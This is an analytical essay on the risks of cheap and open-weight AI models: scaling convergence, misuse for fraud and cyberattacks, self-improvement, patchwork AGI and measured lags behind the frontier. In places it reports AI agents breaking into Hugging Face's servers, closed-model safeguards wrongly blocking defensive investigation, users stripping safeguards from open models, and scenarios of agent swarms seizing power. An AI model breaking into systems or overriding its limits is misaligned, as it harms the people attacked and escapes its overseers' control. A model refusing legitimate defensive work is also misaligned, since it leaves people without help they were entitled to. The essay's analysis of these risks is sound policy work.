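Fogelson and colleagues discuss danger only briefly. They suggest that some harms, such as automating a phishing campaign or guiding a novice through key steps towards a weapon, mostly become possible once a model passes a fixed level of capability. The number of targets an attacker can reach and the speed of an attack, by contrast, may have no upper limit. The papers do not test the applications below, which are inferences from the theorems.

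There is probably a limit to how much a fraudster gains from a more realistic cloned voice. Once the clone convinces the victim's mother over the telephone, a better one adds very little. If so, cheap programs will eventually work as well as expensive ones for this purpose, and improvements in frontier models will not make the cheap programs less dangerous. The scale of the fraud will still depend on the number of calls.

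Attackers and defenders compete to find flaws in software, and an attacker gains only by finding a flaw first. Each improvement therefore matters as long as the other side is improving too. Fogelson and colleagues call measures of success in such contests positional, and note that their theorems do not cover them because the result depends on several parties' abilities at once. The better-equipped side might win every time even as its lead shrinks towards zero. If so, a criminal with a small model should usually lose to a defender who uses a frontier model on the same software.

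But many targets have no such defender. If a hospital runs old software with a published flaw, the attacker only needs a model good enough to exploit it. Beyond that point, a more capable model doesn't help against neglected systems, though it may keep helping against well-defended ones. The same may also be true in biology, where extra capability stops helping once a model can follow a known recipe but keeps helping with designing something that defeats new countermeasures.

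For harms with a ceiling, the delay before cheap models reach the dangerous level matters more than the size of the gap. The equations above imply that this delay gets longer, because a meek developer needs ln 14 / ln 3.92 ≈ 1.93 times as long as the frontier developer to reach any given loss. The meek developer reaches the frontier's year-3 loss in year 5.8 and the frontier's year-10 loss in year 19.3. So the gap in loss can close while the wait for each new ability grows.

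That calculation applies only to people who train their own models from scratch. A person who downloads an open-weight model benefits from the large budget of the company that trained it. Publishing weights and distillation may therefore shorten the delay much more than cheaper training does.

### More access, and a continuing lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the same process without committing to a particular scaling law. They write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)). The function f_h converts an investment of i dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve with time, which has two effects:

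- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, including for those with the largest budgets.

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had already described both effects for models that learn from less data.

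Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with an unspecified "Capability X". At first, nobody can build a model that has it. As efficiency improves, a large investor can build one, then a mid-sized company, and finally an individual. By then, the large investor has moved on to a more capable model. A ceiling on capability weakens the second effect, because the leader cannot improve further while the others keep catching up. Fogelson and colleagues later proved much the same conclusion.

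If dangerous abilities appear first in expensive models, governments can look for them there and prepare before they spread. Pilz and colleagues call this interval a critical period, and want the leading companies to test their models thoroughly and share what they find. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about a "governance window", but warn that it also gives a few organisations time to accumulate power. With specialised models, governments may get no such warning. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which is the meek developer's starting compute budget.

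The continuing lead could also help defenders directly, because a company with a stronger model could use it to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if capabilities reach a ceiling and the company's model is no better than the attacker's, the company could run many more copies. This is the best argument in these papers that a world full of cheap systems could still be fairly safe.

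However, large companies may have no reason to build these defences unless a government pays for them. Automated defence may also need access to sensitive networks, and protecting people from manipulation may mean reading their private messages. In some fields, a stronger model may not be enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a fairly weak protein model, where even a much better model may not find a cure. For such cases, they suggest other controls, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

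Restraint by leading companies does not stop the access effect either. If a company finds that a model is uncontrollable and decides not to deploy it, training a similar model still gets cheaper every year.

### Whether small developers share in the progress

The meek developer depends on getting the same algorithmic gains as everyone else. The assumed factor of 2.8 a year comes from a study of hundreds of past language models, but small developers may not have had access to most of those gains.

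The earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period. Together, the innovations they tested gave less than a 10-fold gain, and adding estimates from other research still left the total under 100-fold. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as training runs grow. The largest was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

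The experiments suggest that a decade of algorithmic progress might amount to a factor of only 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 1.35 a year. If the meek developer's algorithms improved at that rate while the frontier's kept improving by a factor of 2.8 a year, the gap in year 10 would be 0.30 instead of 0.09. This is an extreme case, since the meek developer starts with ten thousand times more compute than 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments also used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the results for larger models are extrapolations.

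Evidence from released models is more favourable to small developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score on a harder version of MMLU fell 50-fold. Shared progress and company-specific techniques contributed about equally to this fall. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

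The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Mertens and colleagues count better data, fine-tuning and the use of teacher models as efficiency, and the earlier experiments mostly did not test these. Small developers get only part of that gain, since large companies own some of the techniques and teacher models. Cheap models can therefore improve quickly while still depending on what those companies choose to share. Fogelson and colleagues argue that, despite such differences, models will converge in the long run on measures with an upper limit, provided shared progress never stops entirely.

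The bias towards large training runs may not be permanent either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they kept getting more compute. If compute were limited for a long time, they might look for algorithms that work well in small runs. A treaty that capped training compute could therefore speed up progress in models small enough to fall under the cap.

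### New training methods and the next few years

The scaling law describes how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. Developers now also train models on synthetic data and with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result holds for either method. A model that learns by attempting tasks could acquire skills that the text does not contain.

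The shape of the returns to reinforcement learning is still unclear. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems a model solves with an S-shaped curve that levels off, which would make it a meek measure. But according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the levelling-off usually appears only far beyond the compute that most developers can afford. Before that point a simpler formula works about as well:

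R(C) = R₀ + B × log(C / C_ref)

R is the measured performance, and R₀, B and C_ref are constants. On this line, each yearly multiplication of the frontier developer's spending adds the same amount to its lead until the line flattens, which it must eventually do because no system can solve more than 100% of a set of problems. Both formulas fit the observed range almost perfectly, but they extrapolate reliably only to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less well in coding and planning, so they cannot show when the line will flatten.

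The assumption that spending keeps growing will also fail eventually. If spending grew 3.57 times a year, the frontier developer who began with $1,000 would be spending $195 billion on a single model by year 15. Gundlach and colleagues find that their result changes little if spending stops growing after five years, because returns have diminished by then. Stopping the growth would matter much more on a measure without a ceiling.

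The theorems describe the limit, and a gap that must eventually close can widen for years first. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two models that are equal in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. They assume that the length of task the frontier model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every seven months, and that the cheap model follows the same path at about 55% of the speed. By their formulas, the frontier model's lead in success rate on one-hour tasks peaks in late 2026, at about 34 percentage points. On four-hour tasks it peaks around the start of 2028, at about 47 points. The cheap model therefore begins to catch up later on longer tasks. Fogelson and colleagues describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

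## Arguments that cheap systems matter little, and the replies

Cheap models that trail the frontier for years are harmless in the meantime only if they lack the abilities that a catastrophe requires. People who hold the low-impact view think cheap models lack these abilities. They also argue that defenders will have better models than attackers, that an attacker needs much more than advice, and that AI can improve itself only with a great deal of computing power.

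### Abilities that small systems lack

The worst outcomes that AI researchers discuss would take extraordinary abilities, which a chatbot on a laptop is nowhere near having. Christiano (2026), who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until that year, warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that billions of AI agents could soon outperform the best humans at almost everything. He also warns that an uncontrolled swarm of them might try to overthrow a government.

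However, a takeover requires unusually high ability, because the AI agents would have to defeat human institutions by themselves. A person who already wants to start an epidemic or shut down a hospital needs help only with the steps they can't manage alone. A model therefore becomes dangerous for misuse at a lower level of ability, and that level varies with the user.

The argument also holds only for a limited time. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, points out that better safety methods do nothing for models already in circulation. He expects people in 2035 to get round the safeguards on today's models easily, and any information those models contain about biological weapons to be just as deadly as it is now. His short forum post is partly guesswork, and it assumes that defences against disease won't improve much before 2035. But his point about old copies is hard to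 dispute, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

### Stronger models for the defence

Scott Alexander, who is neutral on whether to restrict open-weight models, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the best open models have been about six months behind the best closed ones for several years. He argues that this lag gives defenders time to prepare, provided companies learn to control their own models. He expects defenders to have the advantage even after those six months.

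A lead in AI capability protects only the defenders who can use the more capable models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, safeguards on advanced closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified Hugging Face's reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models to help investigate. That month, dozens of companies argued in an open letter that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers.

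This is a single case, and AI companies could fix the problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model. It also fits poorly with fears about cheap systems, because frontier agents carried out the attack and open models helped with the response.

The defenders' lead also depends on frontier developers continuing to advance. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticises a well-known fictional forecast, one version of which has leading developers slow down, and warns that open models may be much riskier in that scenario. One likely reason is that the six-month lead would shrink if the leading companies paused while everyone else carried on. People who rely on that lead therefore have a reason to oppose such a pause.

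### Materials, skill and access

An attacker who gets a recipe for a weapon from a chatbot still needs ingredients, equipment, practice and a way to reach the victims, and the chatbot provides none of these. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that most bioterrorists have been very bad at bioterrorism. The median non-state incident on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks killed no one, and most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, are hard to use on a large scale.

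If materials and equipment are the bottleneck, governments can guard those instead of the models. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues. He accepted that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but thought it would be much smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

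The argument is weaker for skill than for materials, because advice can partly replace skill. An assistant that explains why an experiment failed may give a novice some of the help a trained colleague would. The median is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk, which comes from the rare attack that works. And many digital crimes require no special materials, since an attacker needs only a computer to clone a voice or exploit a published software flaw.

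Once a model's parameters are public, restricting access to it does little to prevent misuse. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models from which users have deliberately removed the safeguards. Misuse of closed models is easier to trace. CBS News explains that Anthropic discovered people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development partly because it runs the model on its own systems. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts.

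Alexander's main reason for not acting early is political. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. At that earlier stage, an anthrax mailing might kill two people instead of one, and governments would panic and ban the models. He recognises that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two points, but he thinks AI-assisted hacking would provide a warning anyway.

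But a ban that follows a warning would not remove the copies that people already have. Krikorian (2026), chief technology officer at Mozilla, which supports open models, makes this point while defending them in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* He writes that Hugging Face already has two million open models, many of which run on a laptop, and that there is no single kill switch. He takes this as a reason not to rely on control, but it also undermines a plan to impose control only after a small disaster.

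### Self-improvement and computing power

Some people who consider AI extremely dangerous still don't worry much about cheap models. Their main fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which do the same, until nobody can contain the result. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that this is the biggest problem people currently face from AI, but that open-weight models are not about to cause it because they are not intelligent enough and cannot work on their own for long enough. danielms adds that companies behind the frontier lack the compute for the necessary experiments and training runs.

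The post proposes that governments stop frontier development, which doesn't require a ban on open-weight models. The author works at a company that serves such models, and discloses this in the first line.

The difference in resources is large. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a single year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. AI also seems to be speeding up research at the frontier. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports on a study of Anthropic's internal work by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, in a passage that Noahpinion's *Does it really matter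 if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes.

Sceptics objected that Anthropic had withheld much of the data from the published version and that its spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities. If they are right, AI deserves less of the credit, but self-improvement is more likely to need frontier compute. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives another reason to think it does. He thinks research has diminishing returns, so faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money. On that view, an intelligence explosion is less likely anywhere, and least likely on cheap hardware.

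On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he changed his mind for this reason. In 2016 he opposed OpenAI's original plan to publish its work because he imagined AI would consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone become a frontier developer. Now he thinks people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it. That claim is too strong for narrow tasks, where fine-tuning can help a lot, but fair for general ability.

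However, the gains from self-improvement might spread beyond the frontier. In *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, Whitfill doubts that self-improvement would give today's leaders a lasting advantage, since competitors can distil any model a company releases publicly. OpenAI claims that DeepSeek distilled its models. A leader could protect itself by keeping its best models for internal use and releasing only weaker or narrower ones.

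The argument from computing power is persuasive about where self-improvement would start. It is much less informative about what cheap models will be able to do a few years later, and it doesn't address misuse, because a person can use a model for fraud or hacking without improving it first.

### The argument from numbers

Even a very small risk per user can become a large one when there are enough users. Suppose that each of N users has a chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, and that their chances are independent. Each user avoids a disaster with probability 1 − p, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore:

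1 − (1 − p)^N

| Number of users, N | Chance per user per year, p | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in a million | 0.0005% |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 63% |
| 5 | 1 in 50 | 9.6% |

With p at one in a million, the risk from five users is negligible, but the risk from 100,000 is alarming. However, the last row shows that five users with very dangerous systems can pose as much risk as 100,000 with slightly dangerous ones. The formula therefore shows that the number of users can matter, but not that cheap systems are the greater danger.

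These values of p are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real value. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* urges readers to examine the pathways, assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims about catastrophe. The important assumptions here are that p is above zero and that each user's chance is independent of the others'.

The relevant p is the risk the AI system adds. The low-impact view amounts to saying that p is zero below some level of ability and that cheap systems are below that level. If so, the number of users makes no difference. Critics think weak systems add a little risk, perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of what a frontier model would add, in which case the number of users matters a great deal.

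The cut-off may also be sharp for each person but fall at different points for different people. A trained microbiologist may need help with one step, while a beginner needs help with twenty. As a model improves, it first becomes dangerous in the hands of the few people who were already close to succeeding. The more people have the model, the more likely it is to reach some of those few. So a test in which novices gain nothing would not prove that p is zero for everyone. But people who were already that close might also have succeeded by other means.

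Users' risks may not be independent, because many users rely on the same model. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model's instructions contain an error that makes them useless to everyone, and a 10% chance that they work. If they work, each user's risk is one in 100,000, so the average risk per user is still one in a million. But the chance of at least one disaster among a million users is now about 10%, compared with 63% if the risks were independent, and it can never exceed 10%, however many users there are. If the instructions do work, the expected number of disasters that year is about ten instead of one.

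Shared flaws therefore make it less likely that any disaster happens, but more likely that several happen together. A first attack also affects the chance of later ones, because it may lead to tighter controls, as Alexander expects, or inspire imitators.

### Abilities that arise in combination

The formula treats every user and system separately. But systems working together may be able to do things none of them can do alone.

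Eric Drexler based a hopeful picture of the future on this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, which he called comprehensive AI services, each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services develop new ones. Together, the services could eventually do anything people asked, at a superhuman level, without any single system needing long-term goals of its own. People could also use some services to check others.

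Critics doubted that such an arrangement would survive competition. Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act for themselves will beat systems that only advise, because they don't have to wait for a human decision and they learn better by choosing what to try next. Richard Ngo, in comments on Drexler's report in 2019, thought that a single general agent would outperform a set of bounded services at work that requires long-term planning across many fields, such as running a company.

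Later developments support the critics on this point. Companies trained general models and then built agents from them. Drexler responded in 2023 with the open agency model, in which general models fill limited roles. Some propose plans, others evaluate them, and people choose among them. This design might well be safer, but competition could still push companies towards agents that need less supervision.

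*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a danger in a similar arrangement. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that this level of ability may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. Tomašev and colleagues expect economic incentives to favor such networks, because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough.

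Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the request and assigns the parts. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from them, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

For this to extend to general ability, the agents would need different skills, which may come from different training, tools or surrounding software. They would also have to find one another and exchange requests, which is why Tomašev and colleagues stress common standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. Finally, something would have to break each task into pieces that the available agents can handle and send each piece to the right one. A central coordinating agent could do this, or the agents could buy skills from each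 other in a market.

Weak agents working in a network must also catch each other's mistakes. If a job takes 20 steps and each agent succeeds at its step 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds 36% of the time. If checkers catch and correct nine errors in ten, the success rate rises to about 90%. But checking can be as hard as the work itself, and the network may have no agent that can do it.

The main weakness of the hypothesis as an argument about cheap systems is that the agent that divides up a new problem, notices a wrong result and tries another approach already needs a good deal of general ability. If only a frontier model can do that job, the network still depends on a frontier model, whose owner can switch it off. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of agents to corporations, but every employee of a corporation is already a general intelligence. According to Noahpinion, Naam also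 argues that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe.

Tomašev and colleagues present the hypothesis as a possibility for a future, much denser network. If it came true, it would be easy to miss, because safety tests examine one model at a time and compute thresholds count one model's training. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, over a wide range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information. The network might also include humans. If the agents set the goals and hired people only for physical or highly specialised tasks, the researchers would still call it patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

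### Damage that accumulates

A catastrophe could happen without one powerful system or a single coordinated network. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, the risk of an abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms build up. These harms, which include manipulation, security failures, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken institutions and interact with one another until a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

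Cheap systems could contribute to a catastrophe of this kind without any of the abilities that a takeover requires, so their lack of those abilities does not rule out this risk. Guarding laboratories does not address it either, since most of these harms are digital or social.

But societies also repair damage. Suppose that AI systems do 10 units of damage a year and that institutions repair a fifth of the accumulated damage each year. The damage levels off at about 50 units. If institutions weaken and repair only a tenth, it levels off at about 100. Collapse follows only if that level is more than the society can bear. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis thus depends as much on whether AI weakens the capacity for repair as on how much harm it does.

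This is hard to test because trust in institutions can fall for many reasons unrelated to AI, and a slow decline looks much the same whether it ends in collapse or recovery. Frontier models may also do as much of the damage as cheap ones, since a popular closed chatbot may have many more users than any small model.

### The vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) covers both the lone attacker and the slow accumulation of harm. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make from common materials. His answer is that a small fraction of people would have used them, and cities could not have survived.

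He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, the world has no effective way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Easy bombs are one kind of vulnerability. In another, many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the total damage is devastating.

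Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and the existence of cheap AI does not show that it is. A cheap model would be a black ball of the first kind only if p were above zero for a harm large enough to devastate civilisation, and if defences failed. His argument adds that stopping every individual who might misuse such a technology could take near-universal surveillance and a much stronger form of global government, which he recognises would bring serious dangers of their own.

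### A few owners of powerful models

Some critics of AI regulation think those dangers are worse than the ones the controls would prevent. Howard argued in 2023 that no one can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, any more than a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the model away from the public and let people use only a restricted service. But people inside the company that built the model would still have full access, and if AI became powerful enough, they would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including governments. People who wanted power would try to steal the model, train their own or take control of the organisations that had one.

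The argument that cheap systems have little effect bears more on large models than on small ones because, if it is right, having a cheap system gives people little protection against the owner of a much better one. The more protection a cheap model does give, the more harm it may do when someone misuses it.

People with good intentions can also want control of the best models. Alexander has defended what he calls "plan C", in which safety-minded companies race ahead, build very powerful AI before anyone else, and use their lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same as openly seeking domination. In both cases, a small group decides it is trustworthy and accelerates a technology it considers dangerous.

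Open-weight models weaken some forms of this power. A company can't withdraw a model from someone who has a copy, change its answers or read what that person types into it. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* describes open models as a safeguard against government interference with access to information. Alexander, too, thinks open-weight models might determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

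Open models spread the use of AI more than its development. Most users depend on a company to train the next model, and that company can stop publishing its models. Equal access to the parameters also does not mean equal power, because the owner of a large data centre can run far more copies of the same model than a household can.

With only a few closed models, it is easier to detect misuse, shut down a faulty system and agree on a pause, because only a few companies have to take part. These advantages depend on the companies keeping their models secure and behaving responsibly. Having many cheap systems gives more protection against censorship, surveillance by AI providers and dependence on a single supplier. It would also make a takeover by self-improving AI less likely, but only if cheap systems replaced frontier development. At present the two exist together, so the world has the dangers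 of both.

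## Measurements of how fast abilities reach cheap hardware

Researchers can roughly measure how long a frontier ability takes to reach cheap systems. They track the size of the smallest model that reaches a given score, how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and how long it takes for a model comparable to the frontier to fit on a consumer graphics card. Most of the delays they find are between four months and a year.

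### How small a capable model can be

The largest set of data on model size is in *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from RAND, a US policy research institute. Puri downloaded test results for over 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions. He then tracked the size of the models that beat a given average. For an average of 35%, the size fell about tenfold in a year, and it also fell for every other average he checked, from 30% to 50%.

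These results are older than the paper's January 2026 date suggests. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so Puri's "past year" can't extend much past that month. The best average on the leaderboard was only 52%. Puri accepts that developers may have tuned models to do well on these tests without making them more useful.

His measure of size is also a little unusual, because at each date he took the 25th percentile of size among the models above the chosen score, rather than the size of the smallest one. That figure could fall just because people uploaded many modified copies of a popular small model.

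A model that is ten times smaller also isn't necessarily ten times cheaper to train. Training data per parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This makes a small model expensive to train for its size but cheap to run, which helps the people who download it more than it helps small developers.

### The computation behind a fraud or a botnet

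Puri next estimated how much computation a criminal or propagandist would need if AI produced all the text, images and speech. To do this, he simulated four campaigns based on real cases.

| Campaign | Real case | What the AI produces | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud against a company | Ubiquiti, which lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails and two images | 15–30 days |
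| Disinformation | Automated accounts posting about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts | 15–30 days |
| Fake nude images for blackmail | The DeepNude app of 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Telephone fraud with a cloned voice | Scams reported in a 2023 survey | One spoken reply | 1–2 seconds |

He measured how many operations small open models needed for each kind of output on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. He then simulated the campaigns many times, randomly varying the number of messages, their length and the size of the model, which ranged from 2 to 30 billion parameters for text. He multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for work he had not simulated, such as researching the victims.

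For every campaign, a single V100 or Apple M2 Ultra, a chip for high-end desktop computers, would be enough for a large part of the estimated range. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimates. Puri says they would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

The disinformation campaign is easy to check by hand. At two operations per parameter for each token, the largest version, with 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each and a 30-billion-parameter model, takes:

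100,000 × 100 × 2 × (30 × 10⁹) = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

A chip that managed 10 trillion useful operations a second would generate the campaign's posts in about 17 hours. The smallest version of the campaign, with 50,000 posts of 50 tokens and a 2-billion-parameter model, takes 10¹⁶ operations, or about 17 minutes. Real chips often spend time waiting for data from memory, but the campaign lasts at least 15 days, which leaves room for delays. The telephone call needs much less computation in total, but the program has to transcribe the victim's words, compose an answer and speak it within a second or two.

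Puri's simulation shows that the computation is cheap, but not that the campaigns would work. He assumes that models with under 30 billion parameters are good enough, and acknowledges that this is not fully proven. As evidence, he cites other researchers' tests in which people recognised faked faces and voices from small models only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. The V100 is an old chip, and the two language models he measured, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, date from 2023, so a criminal today would have better tools than those he tested.

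Computation may never have been the main obstacle. The people who defrauded Ubiquiti in 2015 had no modern language model. AI would have saved them the work of writing emails, but Puri's simulation assumes the attacker already controls the company email accounts, which is probably the harder part. A botnet likewise needs thousands of accounts that the platform doesn't close.

### Ordinary work on the same scale

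Puri also estimated the computation behind five ordinary uses of AI and concluded that each takes more than any of the campaigns, but his own inputs do not support this. The table compares his five estimates with totals for the two text campaigns, calculated from his inputs as above.

| Activity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day's email for phishing at a 1,000-person company | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |
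| Recognising objects during four hours of self-driving | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Training a recommendation system once | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ |
| *Email fraud campaign* | 10¹⁵–7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| *Disinformation campaign* | 10¹⁶–6 × 10¹⁷ |

The disinformation campaign takes more computation than the call centre or the email filter, and about as much as the self-driving car or the protein study. Only the recommendation system clearly takes more. However, Puri underestimates the email filter by multiplying 1,000 employees by 100 emails by 100 tokens and getting 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. With the correct total, the filter would need about 10¹⁶ operations, the same as the smallest disinformation campaign.

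The weaker claim, that harmful and ordinary uses need similar amounts of computation, still holds after these corrections. It is enough to support Puri's policy argument that a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

### How far open-weight models trail

Figures for open-weight models are more recent, but they mostly describe very large models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at four bits per parameter, just storing it would take the memory of 44 Nvidia RTX 5090s, top gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each.

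Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day, Epoch AI found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. An earlier edition, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

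This test is generous to open-weight models, because a model counts as having caught up if the difference could plausibly be noise. If Epoch AI required it to have the higher score, the lag would be six months instead of four. Epoch AI adds that four months may be too short because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. The leading developers of closed models also do not always release their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead.

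For cyberattacks, the best evidence is from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The lag was 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of models released from January to September 2025.

AISI ran two kinds of test:

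- In 70 short tasks, models had to find and exploit flaws, take programs apart or break codes. The tasks ranged from ones that a data analyst could do to ones for an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.
- In a simulated attack on a company network, models had to work through 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and not a leading model for cyberattacks even when it was new.

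V4-Pro's lag on the long attack is therefore more than seven months, and the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better. The longer lag on the longer task may mean that open-weight models are worse at sustained work, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The simulated networks also had no defenders. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

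The US government's testing centre for AI, CAISI, reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. It rated the model equal to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks and, overall, equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their figures do not show that the lag has grown since the summer.

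### From the server to the gaming card

The latest Epoch AI estimate for consumer hardware dates from August 2025. It found that the best open models that could run on one top gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag depended on the measure:

| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests | 6.3 |
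| MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
| LM Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences | 12.4 |

The lag is longest on LM Arena, the only measure based on user preferences rather than answers to set questions. This fits Epoch AI's warning that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. But small models were also improving faster on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

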